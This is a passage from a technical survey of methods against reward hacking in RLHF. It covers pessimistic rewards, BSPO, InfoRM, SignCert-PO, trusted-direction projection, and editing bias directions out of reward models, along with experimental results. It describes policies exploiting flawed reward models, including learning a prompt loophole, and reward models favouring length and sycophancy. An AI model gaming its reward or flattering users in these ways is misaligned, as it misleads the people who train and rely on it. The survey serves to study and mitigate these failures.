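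Using more varied reward models in an ensemble would help with some biases. Gemma-based and Llama-based reward models inherit different values, so their scores might differ where those values matter. But when Kumar and colleagues trained seven starting models on the same forum posts, the models ended up with similar biases. Varying the base model would not reveal a bias that every member of the ensemble learns from the preference data.

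### Pessimism with a single reward model

Estimating which parts of a single reward model's embedding the preference data cover takes less compute than training and running several reward models. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) derives this estimate for a linear reward head w on fixed embeddings.

Let Σ be the sum over training pairs of (h⁺ − h⁻)(h⁺ − h⁻)ᵀ. This matrix records how much the pairs vary along each direction of the embedding. A standard result in the theory of preference learning bounds the error of the fitted head: for some constant B, the true head lies among the heads w′ with

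(w′ − w)ᵀ Σ (w′ − w) ≤ B

Pessimism gives each response the lowest score that any head in this region would give it. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that score is

w · h − √B · √(hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h)

The first term is the ordinary reward. The second term is large when h points in a direction along which the training pairs hardly varied, because the data then provide little information about the head's weight in that direction.

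This penalty can change the order of responses, but it does not measure which responses are better. Suppose quality and length almost always rise together in the training pairs, with a variance of 1 in that direction and only 0.01 in the direction where one rises as the other falls. A response that is one unit better and one unit longer than average has a value of 1.4 for √(hᵀΣ⁻¹h). A response that is one unit worse and one unit longer has a value of 14.1, but so does a response that is one unit better and one unit shorter. The penalty therefore steers the policy toward combinations of features that are common in the training pairs, and it discourages good short answers as much as bad long ones.

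Adversarial policy optimisation (AdvPO) applies this kind of pessimism during training. According to Ono and colleagues, it builds a matrix from the last-layer embeddings of the reward model's training data, derives a confidence region for the reward function, and optimises the policy against a pessimistic reward within that region. AdvPO needs only one reward model, but it requires that model's training data, which developers using someone else's model may not have.

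The penalty also depends on whether all responses share one worst-case head. Ono and colleagues analyse a shared head for a simpler region, where w′ may lie anywhere within a distance ε of w. The penalty is then ε times the length of the policy's average embedding, and it adds a single correction to the gradient that does not depend on how reliable each response's score is. The formula above avoids this by choosing a separate worst-case head for each response, which makes the objective more pessimistic. The two objectives are generally not equal, although Miao and colleagues treat them as equal when they move the minimum inside the average over responses.

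*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) introduces PURM, which learns uncertainty during reward modelling. PURM gives each response a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s instead of a single score. The probability that response 1 beats response 2 becomes the average of σ(z), where z is normal with mean μ₁ − μ₂ and variance s₁² + s₂². Training on ordinary preference pairs narrows the distributions for pairs the model ranks correctly and widens them for pairs it ranks wrongly.

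PURM measures the uncertainty u of a response by how much its reward distribution overlaps with those of other responses. For two responses the overlap is

√(2s₁s₂/(s₁² + s₂²)) · exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (4(s₁² + s₂²)))

Averaging this over many earlier responses gives u, and the policy trains on μ − λu. In a test with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy, the win rate against GPT-4o's responses peaked at 54.7% after 960 steps. It peaked at 49.1% after 640 steps with a standard reward model, and at 50.3% after 896 steps with the worst-case score from five reward models. A penalty strength of λ = 10 worked best, while λ = 50 prevented the policy from learning a stable strategy.

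The overlap is an odd measure for catching reward hacking. If every distribution has a standard deviation of 1, the overlap between two responses falls from 1 when their means are equal to 0.32 when their means are 3 points apart. A response with an extreme score therefore receives a smaller penalty than an average one, unless the model has also learned a wide enough distribution for it.

Sun and colleagues also reversed a growing share of the training labels. PURM's uncertainty rose as the share approached one half, then fell as the reversed labels became the majority. The uncertainty therefore measures how consistent the labels are, and a bias that most annotators share makes them more consistent. Low uncertainty, like agreement within an ensemble, is no evidence that a preference is correct.

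### Staying within the reward model's data

Behaviour-supported policy optimisation (BSPO), Dai and colleagues' method, checks directly whether the reward model was trained on similar text. It keeps the language model's original output layer alongside the reward head, and trains the network both to rank responses and to predict the next token in the preference data. The next-token predictions form a behaviour distribution, which gives the probability that a token would follow the preceding text in that data.

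During PPO, a value function estimates the reward to expect from each partial response. BSPO changes how training computes its targets:

- If the behaviour distribution gives the latest token a positive probability, the target is the usual one.
- If the probability is zero, the target is the lowest possible value.

A neural network almost never outputs exactly zero, so an implementation needs a small cut-off. The policy learns to avoid unsupported tokens, while the ranking of fully supported responses does not change. Dai and colleagues prove that under ideal conditions the policy keeps improving until it reaches the supported policy that is best according to the reward model.

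The BSPO experiments tested whether support predicts the proxy reward model's accuracy. They paired responses from RLHF runs with responses from the initial policy and compared the proxy's choices with those of a gold reward model. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of pairs when the response contained only supported tokens, and on 58.1% when it contained unsupported ones. In ordinary training, the number of unsupported tokens rose sharply as over-optimisation set in. Under BSPO, that number stayed low, and the gold reward kept rising at KL divergences beyond the point where it had begun to fall for policies trained with a KL penalty.

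This is good evidence that unfamiliar text causes part of the decline in quality, and that distance from the reference policy is a poor measure of unfamiliarity. But the proxy was still wrong on about a quarter of the supported pairs. A bias towards lists or long answers that comes from the preference data is supported by definition, so BSPO lets the policy optimise for it. Dai and colleagues state that their method assumes a well-trained reward model.

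### InfoRM and its distance penalty

Miao and colleagues combine a different reward model, InfoRM, with a penalty on unusual responses. InfoRM compresses the embedding into a short vector z, with 128 or 256 entries. An encoder outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each entry, training samples z from these normal distributions, and a small network reads the reward from z. The loss is

Bradley–Terry loss + κ · KL(distribution of z ‖ standard normal distribution)

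The KL term here applies to the embedding z, not the policy. It could be zero if z were the same for every response, so it penalises any information that z carries about a response. Training should therefore retain only information that helps to predict the annotators' choices. Length is such information whenever annotators tend to prefer longer answers, so compression alone is not guaranteed to prevent a length bias. In the experiments, however, policies trained with InfoRM wrote substantially shorter responses than those trained with a standard reward model.

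The second part of the method starts from an observation. The researchers asked GPT-4 to label responses as hacked if they were severely repetitive, needlessly cautious or off-topic. In InfoRM's compressed space, these responses lay far from the reference policy's responses. The measure is the Mahalanobis distance,

D = √((z − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − m))

where m and S are the mean and covariance of z over the reference policy's responses. Dividing by the covariance makes a deviation count for more in directions where ordinary responses vary little. Training then maximises r − γD, where γ sets the strength of the penalty.

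This has nearly the same form as the pessimistic reward, and Miao and colleagues call the two equivalent. Their derivation assumes that the reward is linear in z, although InfoRM computes it from z with a small nonlinear network. It also assumes that the compared responses come from the reference policy and that z has mean zero, so that the covariance of the training pairs is proportional to S. The derivation yields a penalty on the distance from zero, and Miao and colleagues add the centre m afterwards without deriving it.

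They trained four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness, then used GPT-4 to compare the resulting policies. The table shows the percentages of wins, ties and losses for Llama 2 7B.

| Comparison | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| InfoRM against a standard reward model | 58.5 / 27.6 / 13.9 | 63.6 / 28.8 / 7.6 |
| InfoRM against a standard reward model with a KL penalty | 64.4 / 25.7 / 9.9 | 34.9 / 36.7 / 28.4 |
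| InfoRM with the distance penalty against InfoRM alone | 28.2 / 47.6 / 24.2 | 39.2 / 44.5 / 16.3 |
| InfoRM with the distance penalty against InfoRM with a KL penalty | 57.0 / 30.0 / 13.0 | 30.0 / 45.8 / 24.2 |

InfoRM accounted for most of the improvement in helpfulness, and the distance penalty added little. The penalty mattered more for harmlessness, where hacking was more common. In the harmlessness comparisons for Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, InfoRM alone lost slightly more often than it won against a standard reward model with a KL penalty. With the distance penalty added, it won more often than it lost. InfoRM's advantage on reward benchmarks was modest. For Llama 2, accuracy rose from 64.9% to 68.7% on RewardBench and from 62.1% to 63.3% on RM-Bench.

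The distance can also be used to detect reward hacking during training. If the reference policy's responses are normally distributed in the compressed space, D² follows a chi-squared distribution, and a test at the 1% level should flag about 1% of them. The share of flagged responses stayed low early in training and rose sharply when hacking began. With a standard reward model, stopping training at that point produced a better policy than using a KL penalty. The test depends on InfoRM's compressed space, because outliers in a standard reward model's embedding did not reliably correspond to hacked responses.

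### When restraint is enough

These methods work best against errors that are accidental or extreme. Ensembles average out mistakes that vary with the random seed. Bounded rewards limit what a policy can gain from a rare, vastly overrated output, and they can keep PPO from collapsing. BSPO and the distance penalty discourage text unlike anything in their reference data. A developer with a flawed reward model and no better labels can use these methods to keep the early gains of optimisation.

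These methods may miss a moderate bias toward familiar features. A response that is relevant and fluent but slightly too agreeable may lie close to the centre of the reference policy's distribution and contain only supported tokens, and every member of an ensemble may overrate it. The experiments with InfoRM provide little evidence about such responses, because the criteria GPT-4 used to identify hacked responses covered repetition, excessive caution and irrelevance.

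## Correcting the sign of individual policy updates

Penalties and ensembles change the reward before the policy learns from it. Other methods leave the reward model and its scores unchanged and modify the policy gradient. The most developed of these for learned rewards is Sign-Certified Policy Optimization (SignCert-PO), by Ono and colleagues, which weakens or reverses the gradient terms of responses whose advantages could easily have had the opposite sign.

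### How much a wrong sign costs

Kim (2026), in *MC-GRPO*, measured the damage from sign errors by flipping the signs of a random share of the advantages during training. The model was a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3, trained on school mathematics problems with eight sampled responses per problem. Final accuracy fell steadily as the share of flipped signs grew, and flipping 5% of them lowered it by about 4%.

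Kim subtracts the group's median reward instead of its mean to limit the sign errors that one unusual reward can cause in a small group. This raised accuracy from 78.9% to 83.5% with two responses per problem but made almost no difference with eight. But a median does not correct a bias. In the example with four responses, it would lower the advantage of the best response, A, from −0.05 to −0.20.

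Noise in the rewards themselves flips signs too. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) derives how often GRPO gets a sign right when the errors are independent and normally distributed. For a response whose true reward lies one standard deviation from the group mean, the probability is

P(correct sign) = Φ(√SNR / √(1 − 1/G))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, G is the group size, and SNR is the variance of the true rewards divided by the variance of the noise. With eight responses and an SNR of 1, 86% of such signs are correct, but only 70% are for a response half a standard deviation from the mean. Independent errors affect different responses each time, whereas a bias repeatedly flips the signs for the same kind of response.

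### The certified radius

SignCert-PO measures how far the reward head would have to change before an advantage changed sign. Let h̄ be the mean embedding of the responses to a prompt. The constant b cancels, so under Dr. GRPO the advantage of response j is

A_j = w · (h_j − h̄)

If the head changes from w to w + δ, the advantage becomes A_j + δ · (h_j − h̄). A change of a given length does most to reverse a positive advantage when δ points directly against h_j − h̄, and most to reverse a negative one when it points along it. The advantage therefore reaches zero once δ has length

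Δ_j = |A_j| / ‖h_j − h̄‖

Ono and colleagues call this the certified sign-preservation radius. It is small when the response's score is close to the group average, or when its embedding is far from those of the other responses.

The calculation varies only the reward model's head and holds the rest of the network fixed. Varying every parameter would require a separate gradient for each response, which quickly exhausted the available memory. To first order, the radius over all parameters is never larger than the head-only radius, so SignCert-PO tends to overstate how stable a sign is.

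### Shrinking some updates and reversing others

For each response separately, Ono and colleagues find the worst head within a distance ε of w. This is the head that lowers a positive advantage, or raises a negative one, as far as possible. The result is a weight on the original advantage:

corrected advantage = ρ_j · A_j, where ρ_j = 1 − ε/Δ_j

A response with a radius of 4ε keeps three quarters of its advantage, and one with a radius of ε contributes nothing. If the radius is smaller than ε, the weight is negative, and the update pushes the response in the opposite direction from the one the reward model indicated.

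Training resets ε for each batch to a chosen quantile of the radii of its responses. With a quantile of 0.4, about 40% of the responses have a radius below ε. Ono and colleagues do not clip the weights at zero, so training reverses the updates for all of these responses.

The four-response example can serve as a test. Suppose the three entries of the embedding are quality, length and confidence, the head is w = (1, 0.8, 0.6), and the batch quantile gives ε = 0.1.

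| Response | Quality | Advantage | Distance from mean embedding | Radius | Weight | Corrected advantage | Advantage with one shared worst-case head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −0.05 | 1.46 | 0.03 | −1.92 | +0.10 | −0.04 |
| B | 1 | +0.55 | 1.46 | 0.38 | 0.73 | +0.40 | +0.52 |
| C | 0 | −0.85 | 1.77 | 0.48 | 0.79 | −0.67 | −0.81 |
| D | 1 | +0.35 | 0.35 | 0.99 | 0.90 | +0.31 | +0.32 |

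A is far from the other responses, but its radius is tiny because its high quality and its lack of length and confidence almost cancel in the score. SignCert-PO turns the small push down on A into a small push up. The angle between the updates and the true reward falls from 58 to about 50 degrees, although B still receives the largest push up.

The correction worked here partly by luck, because the calculation does not identify quality as the feature that matters. If people had wanted length and the reward model had overrated quality, A would have been one of the worst responses, and SignCert-PO would still have reversed A's update. When a radius is below ε, some heads in the region give the response a positive advantage and others a negative one. Skipping such a response would be more cautious than reversing its update, as SignCert-PO does.

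### One worst case for all responses

Robust optimisation more often assumes a single worst-case head for the whole objective. This has no effect when the objective is the sum of the advantages in a group, because that sum is zero under every head. When the objective is the policy's average reward, it gives the previous section's penalty on the length of the average embedding.

In the example, this penalty amounts to rescoring every response with the head (0.93, 0.75, 0.55). A's advantage stays negative, and C, the worst response, gains the most (last column of the table).

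Ono and colleagues compared the two approaches in a small simulation with eight possible actions, two of which the proxy was designed to overrate. They tried 20 strengths of the shared penalty, and even the best only partly prevented reward hacking. SignCert-PO reached the highest true reward. However, it assumes a separate worst case for each response, and there may be no single head that is wrong about every response in the assumed way, so the method is more pessimistic than the region around w strictly justifies.

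### Results on summaries and instructions

The main experiments used TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts to summarise, and AlpacaFarm, a benchmark of general instructions. The researchers optimised Pythia and Qwen2.5 policies against proxy reward models trained on labels from a gold reward model, which was Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model for the smaller policies and GPT-4.1 Nano for the larger ones. A policy's win rate is the share of its responses that the judge preferred to the dataset's reference responses.

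The table gives final win rates, in per cent, for the 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy on TL;DR. Gemma 3 27B was an extra judge that was not used in training.

| Method | Gold model | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | 21.0 | 13.3 |
| Ensemble of three reward models | 6.1 | 3.5 |
| BSPO | 40.4 | 21.9 |
| AdvPO | 47.0 | 25.1 |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0 | 43.7 |

The second judge gave lower win rates but ranked the methods in the same order. SignCert-PO needs neither extra reward models nor the reward model's training data. Its training steps took about as long as Dr. GRPO's, while AdvPO's took almost 50% longer. But Ono and colleagues had to write their own versions of BSPO and AdvPO, and they chose every method's settings by its win rate on the evaluation prompts.

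SignCert-PO had the highest win rate in most of the other settings, but not with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy on TL;DR, where it reached 66.0%, compared with 78.3% for BSPO and 66.9% for Dr. GRPO. With a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia policy, SignCert-PO narrowly led Dr. GRPO, 89.0% to 87.3%. On AlpacaFarm, SignCert-PO with the smaller Qwen2.5 policy produced the response with the highest gold reward for 210 of 512 prompts.

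The advantage also depended on how well the proxy had been trained. The next table compares final win rates (%) on TL;DR for different numbers of preference pairs. SignCert-PO's figures are for the best of six quantiles.

| Preference pairs | Pythia 1B, Dr. GRPO | Pythia 1B, SignCert-PO | Qwen2.5 1.5B, Dr. GRPO | Qwen2.5 1.5B, SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 116,000 | 21.0 | 60.0 | 66.9 | 66.0 |
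| about 0.6 million | 63.3 | 68.0 | 94.5 | 95.9 |
| about 1.2 million | 55.3 | 77.9 | 94.3 | 95.7 |
| 2.3 million | 64.1 | 56.1 | 95.3 | 96.9 |

The gains are large for Pythia, except with the most data, and negligible for Qwen2.5. One possible reason is that a quantile always reverses the same share of updates, however accurate the reward model is.

Ono and colleagues also tracked how often the proxy and the gold model agreed on pairs of responses from the current policy. With the smallest dataset, the Pythia proxy's agreement with the gold model averaged 52.9% over training under Dr. GRPO, little better than chance, and 62.8% under SignCert-PO at its best setting. A quantile of 0.5 raised agreement to 64.6% but lowered the win rate to 53.4%. For Qwen2.5, agreement was already 65.8% under Dr. GRPO, so there were fewer errors to avoid.

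### Whether the direction changed

The 21.0% and 60.0% figures are for the final policies, and Dr. GRPO's had collapsed by then. Its gold reward peaked at a KL of about 100 and then fell. SignCert-PO, with the same KL coefficient of 0.01, finished above that peak at a much lower KL. Stronger KL penalties kept Dr. GRPO closer to the reference policy, but no setting matched SignCert-PO's highest gold reward. SignCert-PO therefore passes the equal-KL test for this policy, and damping alone should not be enough to pass it.

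At their best checkpoints, SignCert-PO had a win rate of 62.1% and Dr. GRPO had 55.8%, a much smaller margin than the 39 points separating the final policies. About 35 of those 39 points come from Dr. GRPO's collapse after its best checkpoint. For Qwen2.5 on the same task, the final win rates don't indicate that SignCert-PO updates the policy in a better direction.

In an ablation, Ono and colleagues replaced the radius with a measure that depends only on the size of the advantage and ignores the embedding's distance from the group mean. This version finished at 54.3%, no better than Dr. GRPO's peak. Distance therefore seems to account for the rest of the gain, even though it varied little between heavily and lightly weighted responses in the full method.

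Ackermann and colleagues' results are another reason to interpret the 21.0% cautiously. Their GRPO runs used the same task, gold model and size of Pythia policy, and reached 62.2% after careful tuning of the KL penalty. Differences in the preference data may explain the gap, since Dr. GRPO also exceeded 60% in Ono and colleagues' runs with more preference pairs.

SignCert-PO does not replace the KL penalty either. When Ono and colleagues lowered β to 0.001, it collapsed along with Dr. GRPO.

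### A firmly held bias has a large radius

Because the advantage is itself w · (h_j − h̄), the radius simplifies to

Δ_j = ‖w‖ · |cos ψ_j|

where ψ_j is the angle between the head and the response's deviation from the group mean. The radius is largest for responses that differ from the others in exactly the way the reward model rewards or penalises most.

If two responses in the example are equally good but one is two units longer, their advantages are +0.8 and −0.8. Each has a radius of 0.8, larger than those of A, B and C. At ε = 0.1, SignCert-PO keeps 88% of the push toward the longer response. If the head gave length twice as much weight, the radius would double and SignCert-PO would keep 94%, so the method reduces the push by a smaller share when the bias is stronger.

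Ono and colleagues found that signs with a larger radius agreed more often with the gold model's. They were also more likely to survive random changes to the whole proxy, with a rank correlation of 0.72. But the proxy had learned from the gold model's labels, so these experiments test only whether the radius detects mistakes in learning the labels, not biases in the labels themselves.

One of the paper's sample summaries suggests that some of the reward model's bias can survive SignCert-PO. For a post by a teenager unsure how to let a girl down, the ensemble's policy mostly repeated the word "help". SignCert-PO's summary was readable and had a far higher gold reward than Dr. GRPO's, but it still ended "Am worried about hurting relationship? Help!"

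Gradient regularisation, which steers training away from sharp peaks in the proxy reward, has a similar weakness. Ackermann and colleagues subtract γ‖∇J‖² from the objective, where J is the average proxy reward and γ sets the strength of the penalty. They estimate the penalty's effect by computing the gradient a second time at slightly shifted parameters. On AlpacaFarm, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy reached a win rate of 59.2% with this penalty, 52.8% with a KL penalty and 44.2% with neither. The researchers warn that the method may favour flat regions where the reward is wrong. A steady bonus for length could create such a region, because each extra sentence changes the score only a little.

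### Agreement within a batch

*GEOALIGN* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) evaluates each response against the rest of the batch. It pairs responses to the same prompt and subtracts the policy's hidden state for the lower-scoring response from its hidden state for the higher-scoring one. A small network, trained for 50 steps in each round, maps the resulting vectors into a space where they point in more similar directions. The average of the mapped vectors, weighted by each pair's difference in reward, is the consensus direction.

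The method then measures how far each response's pairs deviate from the consensus. It replaces the few most deviant responses with others to the same prompt, choosing the highest-scoring remaining response half the time and a random one otherwise. In tests on dialogue and mathematics with two Qwen3 models, this improved final performance and made training less erratic compared with several alternatives, including PAR.

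This should help when a few responses earn high rewards for unusual reasons. The consensus could make matters worse when a bias is common. If longer responses score higher for most prompts, the consensus direction points partly toward length, and a pair in which a good short answer beats a long one becomes the outlier. Weighting by the difference in reward gives more influence to the pairs where the bias is largest.

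### Keeping updates in a trusted subspace

All these methods use information from the run they are correcting. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* instead takes its reference from a short training run on clean data. It builds on *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025), which found that a single dominant direction in each weight matrix's total change accounts for much of the reasoning improvement from reinforcement learning.

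The researchers compared this direction at steps 20 and 80 of a clean run and of a reward-hacking run that exploited a loophole. In the clean run, the similarity between the two steps averaged about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. In the reward-hacking run, it averaged about 0.2 lower and fell below 0.1 in some layers. This doesn't establish that the change in direction causes reward hacking, since learning any new behaviour might produce a similar change.

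The method, trusted-direction projection, has three steps:

1. Train the model briefly on clean supervised examples and record the change in each weight matrix.
2. Use singular value decomposition to find the K output directions along which the matrix changed most. These form the columns of a matrix U.
3. During reinforcement learning, replace each gradient G with U Λ Uᵀ G, which discards everything outside those K directions.

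The diagonal matrix Λ weights each direction by its share of the K singular values. A small K keeps training close to the clean run, while a larger K allows more learning but also more reward hacking.

The experiment trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics problems with a loophole in the prompt, then measured the true reward on problems without it.

| Method | Peak true reward | After one epoch | After two epochs |
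|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularisation | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Projection, K = 1 | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Projection, K = 5 | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Projection, K = 10 | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

Under ordinary training, the policy learned the loophole within about 50 steps. With K = 1, the proxy reward had not reached the same level after 400 steps. With K = 5 or 10, the policy avoided the loophole for about 200 steps. At the reported batch size, two epochs are roughly 190 steps, so the table ends at about the point where the K = 5 and K = 10 runs would begin to exploit the loophole.

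The projected runs also peaked slightly higher than ordinary training, which is modest evidence that projection improves the direction of the updates. But projection also shrinks the gradient, and the paper does not compare the runs at equal KL, so some of the delay may come from the smaller gradient.

The loophole was an artefact in the prompt that clean examples could leave out. With a learned reward, developers would need warm-up examples that do not favour length, flattery or whatever else the reward model overrates. If the warm-up answers were too long, the trusted subspace could include the directions that make answers longer, and the projection would let those updates through.

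## Removing bias directions from a trained reward model

A developer who knows which feature a reward model overrates can edit the trained model so that its scores depend less on that feature. The edit needs no retraining and takes effect before optimisation begins. It can also reduce consistent biases that many reward models share, such as a bias towards long answers, which ensembles and sign correction mostly leave in place. The difficulty is finding a direction in the embedding that encodes the bias and little else.

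### Five biases in five reward models

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five open reward models. Three are from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, including an 8-billion-parameter Llama-based model that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. The other two are a Llama-based model from the Allen Institute for AI and a 2023 model based on DeBERTa.

One test of length bias uses three solutions to each of a set of school mathematics problems: a short correct one (171 words on average), a wrong one of similar length, and a verbose rewrite of the correct one (477 words on average). A reward model with no length bias should prefer the correct solution to the wrong one equally often whether the correct one is short or verbose. DeBERTa preferred the correct solution 49.5% of the time when it was short, no better than guessing, and 83.7% of the time when it was verbose.

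The four newer models had the opposite bias. The Allen Institute model's accuracy fell from 81.2% to 56.2% when the correct solution was verbose. The developers of these models had curated their training data to remove the preference for length, and they seem to have overcorrected. A reward model can reasonably penalise padding, but it shouldn't penalise it more than a wrong answer.

To test how reward models treat uncertainty, Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before some of the answers to four sets of questions. When only the correct answer had this prefix, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 points. The models also preferred wrong answers without the prefix to the same answers with it. On mathematics questions, the leading Skywork model preferred the hedged version of a wrong answer less than 1% of the time.

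The position of the correct answer also affected accuracy. As it moved between options A and D, the standard deviation of accuracy across positions ranged from under 1 to 28 points, depending on the model and the question set. DeBERTa favoured the last option, while the newer models favoured the first option over the last.

In the sycophancy test, the user's message included a suggested answer. Fein and colleagues counted only questions that a reward model answered correctly without a suggestion, so that following a wrong suggestion was clearly an error. The models made this error between 24% and 63% of the time.

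The last test examined whether reward models favour the writing style of particular language models. For 4,800 responses, the researchers calculated how probable each was under one language model compared with nine others, then correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but all five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.37. The test does not control for quality, so this text may have scored higher partly because it was better.

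### From a direction in the embedding to a new reward head

Fein and colleagues' correction starts from two groups of examples that differ in the unwanted feature, such as verbose and short versions of the same correct solutions. The bias direction is the difference between the groups' mean embeddings, scaled to length 1:

p = (mean of h₊ − mean of h₋) / ‖mean of h₊ − mean of h₋‖

Null-space projection then subtracts each embedding's component along p:

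h_new = h − α(p · h)p

Most of the experiments use a strength of α = 1, which removes the component completely. To remove several biases at once, the researchers first make the bias directions perpendicular to one another.

Putting the new embedding into the formula for the score gives

w · h_new + b = w · h − α(p · h)(w · p) + b = [w − α(w · p)p] · h + b

Projecting every embedding is therefore the same as replacing the reward head w once with

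w_new = w − α(w · p)p

The edited model costs no more to run than the original. If Δh is the difference between two responses' embeddings and Δr the difference between their scores, the edit changes the score gap to

Δr_new = Δr − α(w · p)(p · Δh)

The ranking reverses when the subtracted term has the same sign as Δr and a larger magnitude. Unlike rescaling, this correction can therefore change which response the policy converges on.

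In the example with four responses, the head's weights on quality, length and confidence are (1, 0.8, 0.6). If p is exactly the length direction, (0, 1, 0), the new head is (1, 0, 0.6), and the best response, A, ranks first.

Now suppose the long examples used to estimate p were also better than the short ones, so p is (0.6, 0.8, 0). The product w · p is 1.24, and the new head is about (0.26, −0.19, 0.60). C, the worst response, now has the highest score because the edit removed most of the weight on quality along with the weight on length.

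At α = 1, the new head satisfies w_new · p = 0. Since p points from one group's mean embedding to the other's, the two groups now have the same average score. This is correct if the groups are equally good, as with two versions of the same solution. If one group is better, the edit also removes the score difference due to quality. The averages are guaranteed to match only on the examples used to estimate p, so the edit has to be tested on other data.

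### What the projection changed

The table shows the effect on length and uncertainty. The solution columns give the percentage of cases in which the model preferred the correct solution to a wrong one. The hedging columns give the points of accuracy lost when the correct answer expressed doubt.

| Reward model | Short solution | Verbose solution | Verbose solution, projected | Loss from hedging | Loss from hedging, projected |
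|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | 46.6 | 9.4 | −3.6 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 75.9 | 30.6 | −1.5 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 81.4 | 23.1 | 1.8 |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 75.5 | 22.6 | 0.5 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 69.8 | 27.1 | 0.8 |

DeBERTa's accuracy on verbose solutions fell to about the level of guessing, because its earlier success had come from their length. The newer models regained much of the accuracy they had lost on verbose solutions, except for the Llama-based Skywork model, whose gain was not statistically significant. The newer models' accuracy on short solutions changed by less than one point.

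Removing the bias against hedging also weakened the models' preference for direct correct answers. On mathematics questions that the Llama-based Skywork model ranked correctly, it had always scored the direct correct answer above the hedged one. After projection, it did so only 60% of the time, although the direct answer is better.

Position bias fell less consistently. On multiple-choice mathematics, the standard deviation across positions fell from 27.7 to 4.3 points for DeBERTa but only from 17.2 to 16.0 for the smallest Skywork model.

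Fein and colleagues ran the reward models on RewardBench 2 to see whether the edits had harmed their general performance. Average accuracy was 70.1% before any edit, 70.1% after the uncertainty edit, and 69.3% after either the length edit or a combination of edits. They conclude that the edits do no significant harm, but their statistical test allowed a loss of up to 5 points, about the gap between the first and fifth models on the leaderboard. The Allen Institute model lost 1.9 points from the length edit.

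On the same benchmark, the length edit lowered the correlation between DeBERTa's scores and response length from 0.61 to 0.07, but raised it from 0.37 to 0.44 for the Allen Institute model. The edit had reduced that model's penalty on verbose answers, as intended, but the model's scores on RewardBench 2 already rose with length. A direction estimated on mathematics solutions can therefore correct a bias against long answers on one dataset and strengthen a bias towards them on another.

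Best-of-N sampling is closer to how developers use reward models. With 64 candidate answers to each mathematics problem, projection reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length within a problem from 0.076 to 0.007. Accuracy rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%, and almost all of the gain came from DeBERTa. For AlpacaEval's general instructions, the researchers estimated new length directions from the longest and shortest responses to each prompt. After adjustment for length, the responses chosen by the edited model beat those chosen by the original slightly more than half the time for four of the five models. For the Allen Institute model, they won only 46% of the time.

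### Why sycophancy resisted the edit

A bias direction can also carry information that the reward model needs. Fein and colleagues found this when they added a statement of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and measured whether the models preferred high confidence for correct answers. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen-based Skywork model, the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.39 at α = 1, then fell to almost zero at α = 1.5. For the Llama-based Skywork model, half-strength projection preserved the initial correlation of 0.35, but full projection cut it to 0.13.

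Sycophancy is a harder case. The researchers estimated its direction from answers that agreed or disagreed with the user's suggestion. On questions that the models had answered correctly without help, removing this direction reduced agreement with wrong suggestions from 44% to 38%, averaged over the five models and four sets of questions. On questions that the models had answered wrongly, it also reduced acceptance of correct suggestions, from 51% to 27%.

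The edit thus reduced acceptance of correct suggestions far more than it reduced agreement with wrong users. For the Allen Institute model on mathematics, it made both measures worse. Agreement with wrong users rose from 76% to 89%, and acceptance of correct suggestions fell from 96% to 28%.

The two kinds of agreement may fall together because agreeing with the user moves the embedding along the same direction p whether or not the user is right. The original head would then add the same bonus, w · p per unit, in both cases, and projection would remove both. Without the bonus for agreeing with a user who is right, the reward model could no longer learn from a user who knows the answer. A new head can treat the cases differently only if some other direction in the embedding separates them.

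Fein and colleagues tested for such a direction by training a linear classifier to distinguish the embeddings of agreement with a user who is right from those of agreement with a user who is wrong. The probability that the classifier would rank a random example of one kind above a random example of the other ranged from 0.49 to 0.77 across the reward models, where 0.5 is chance. For length, this probability was at least 0.996 in the four newer models. After the researchers removed the classifier's direction and trained a new classifier, it dropped to 0.51 for the Allen Institute model, so a single direction held nearly all the linear information about length. It dropped only to 0.77 for the smallest Skywork model, so removing one direction from that model leaves part of the length signal in place.

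The researchers call length, uncertainty and position low-complexity biases because a linear edit largely corrects them. They call sycophancy and model style high-complexity biases because a linear edit does not. Both kinds affect the score through w · h, since the reward head is linear. But a high-complexity bias arises earlier, in the body of the network. There, a feature may move the embedding differently depending on the context or share a direction with quality, and editing the head can't undo either effect.

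### BiasReducer

Fein and colleagues' method requires a developer to decide in advance which bias to remove. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, instead prepare edits for seven attributes and choose among them for each new dataset. The attributes are length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy.

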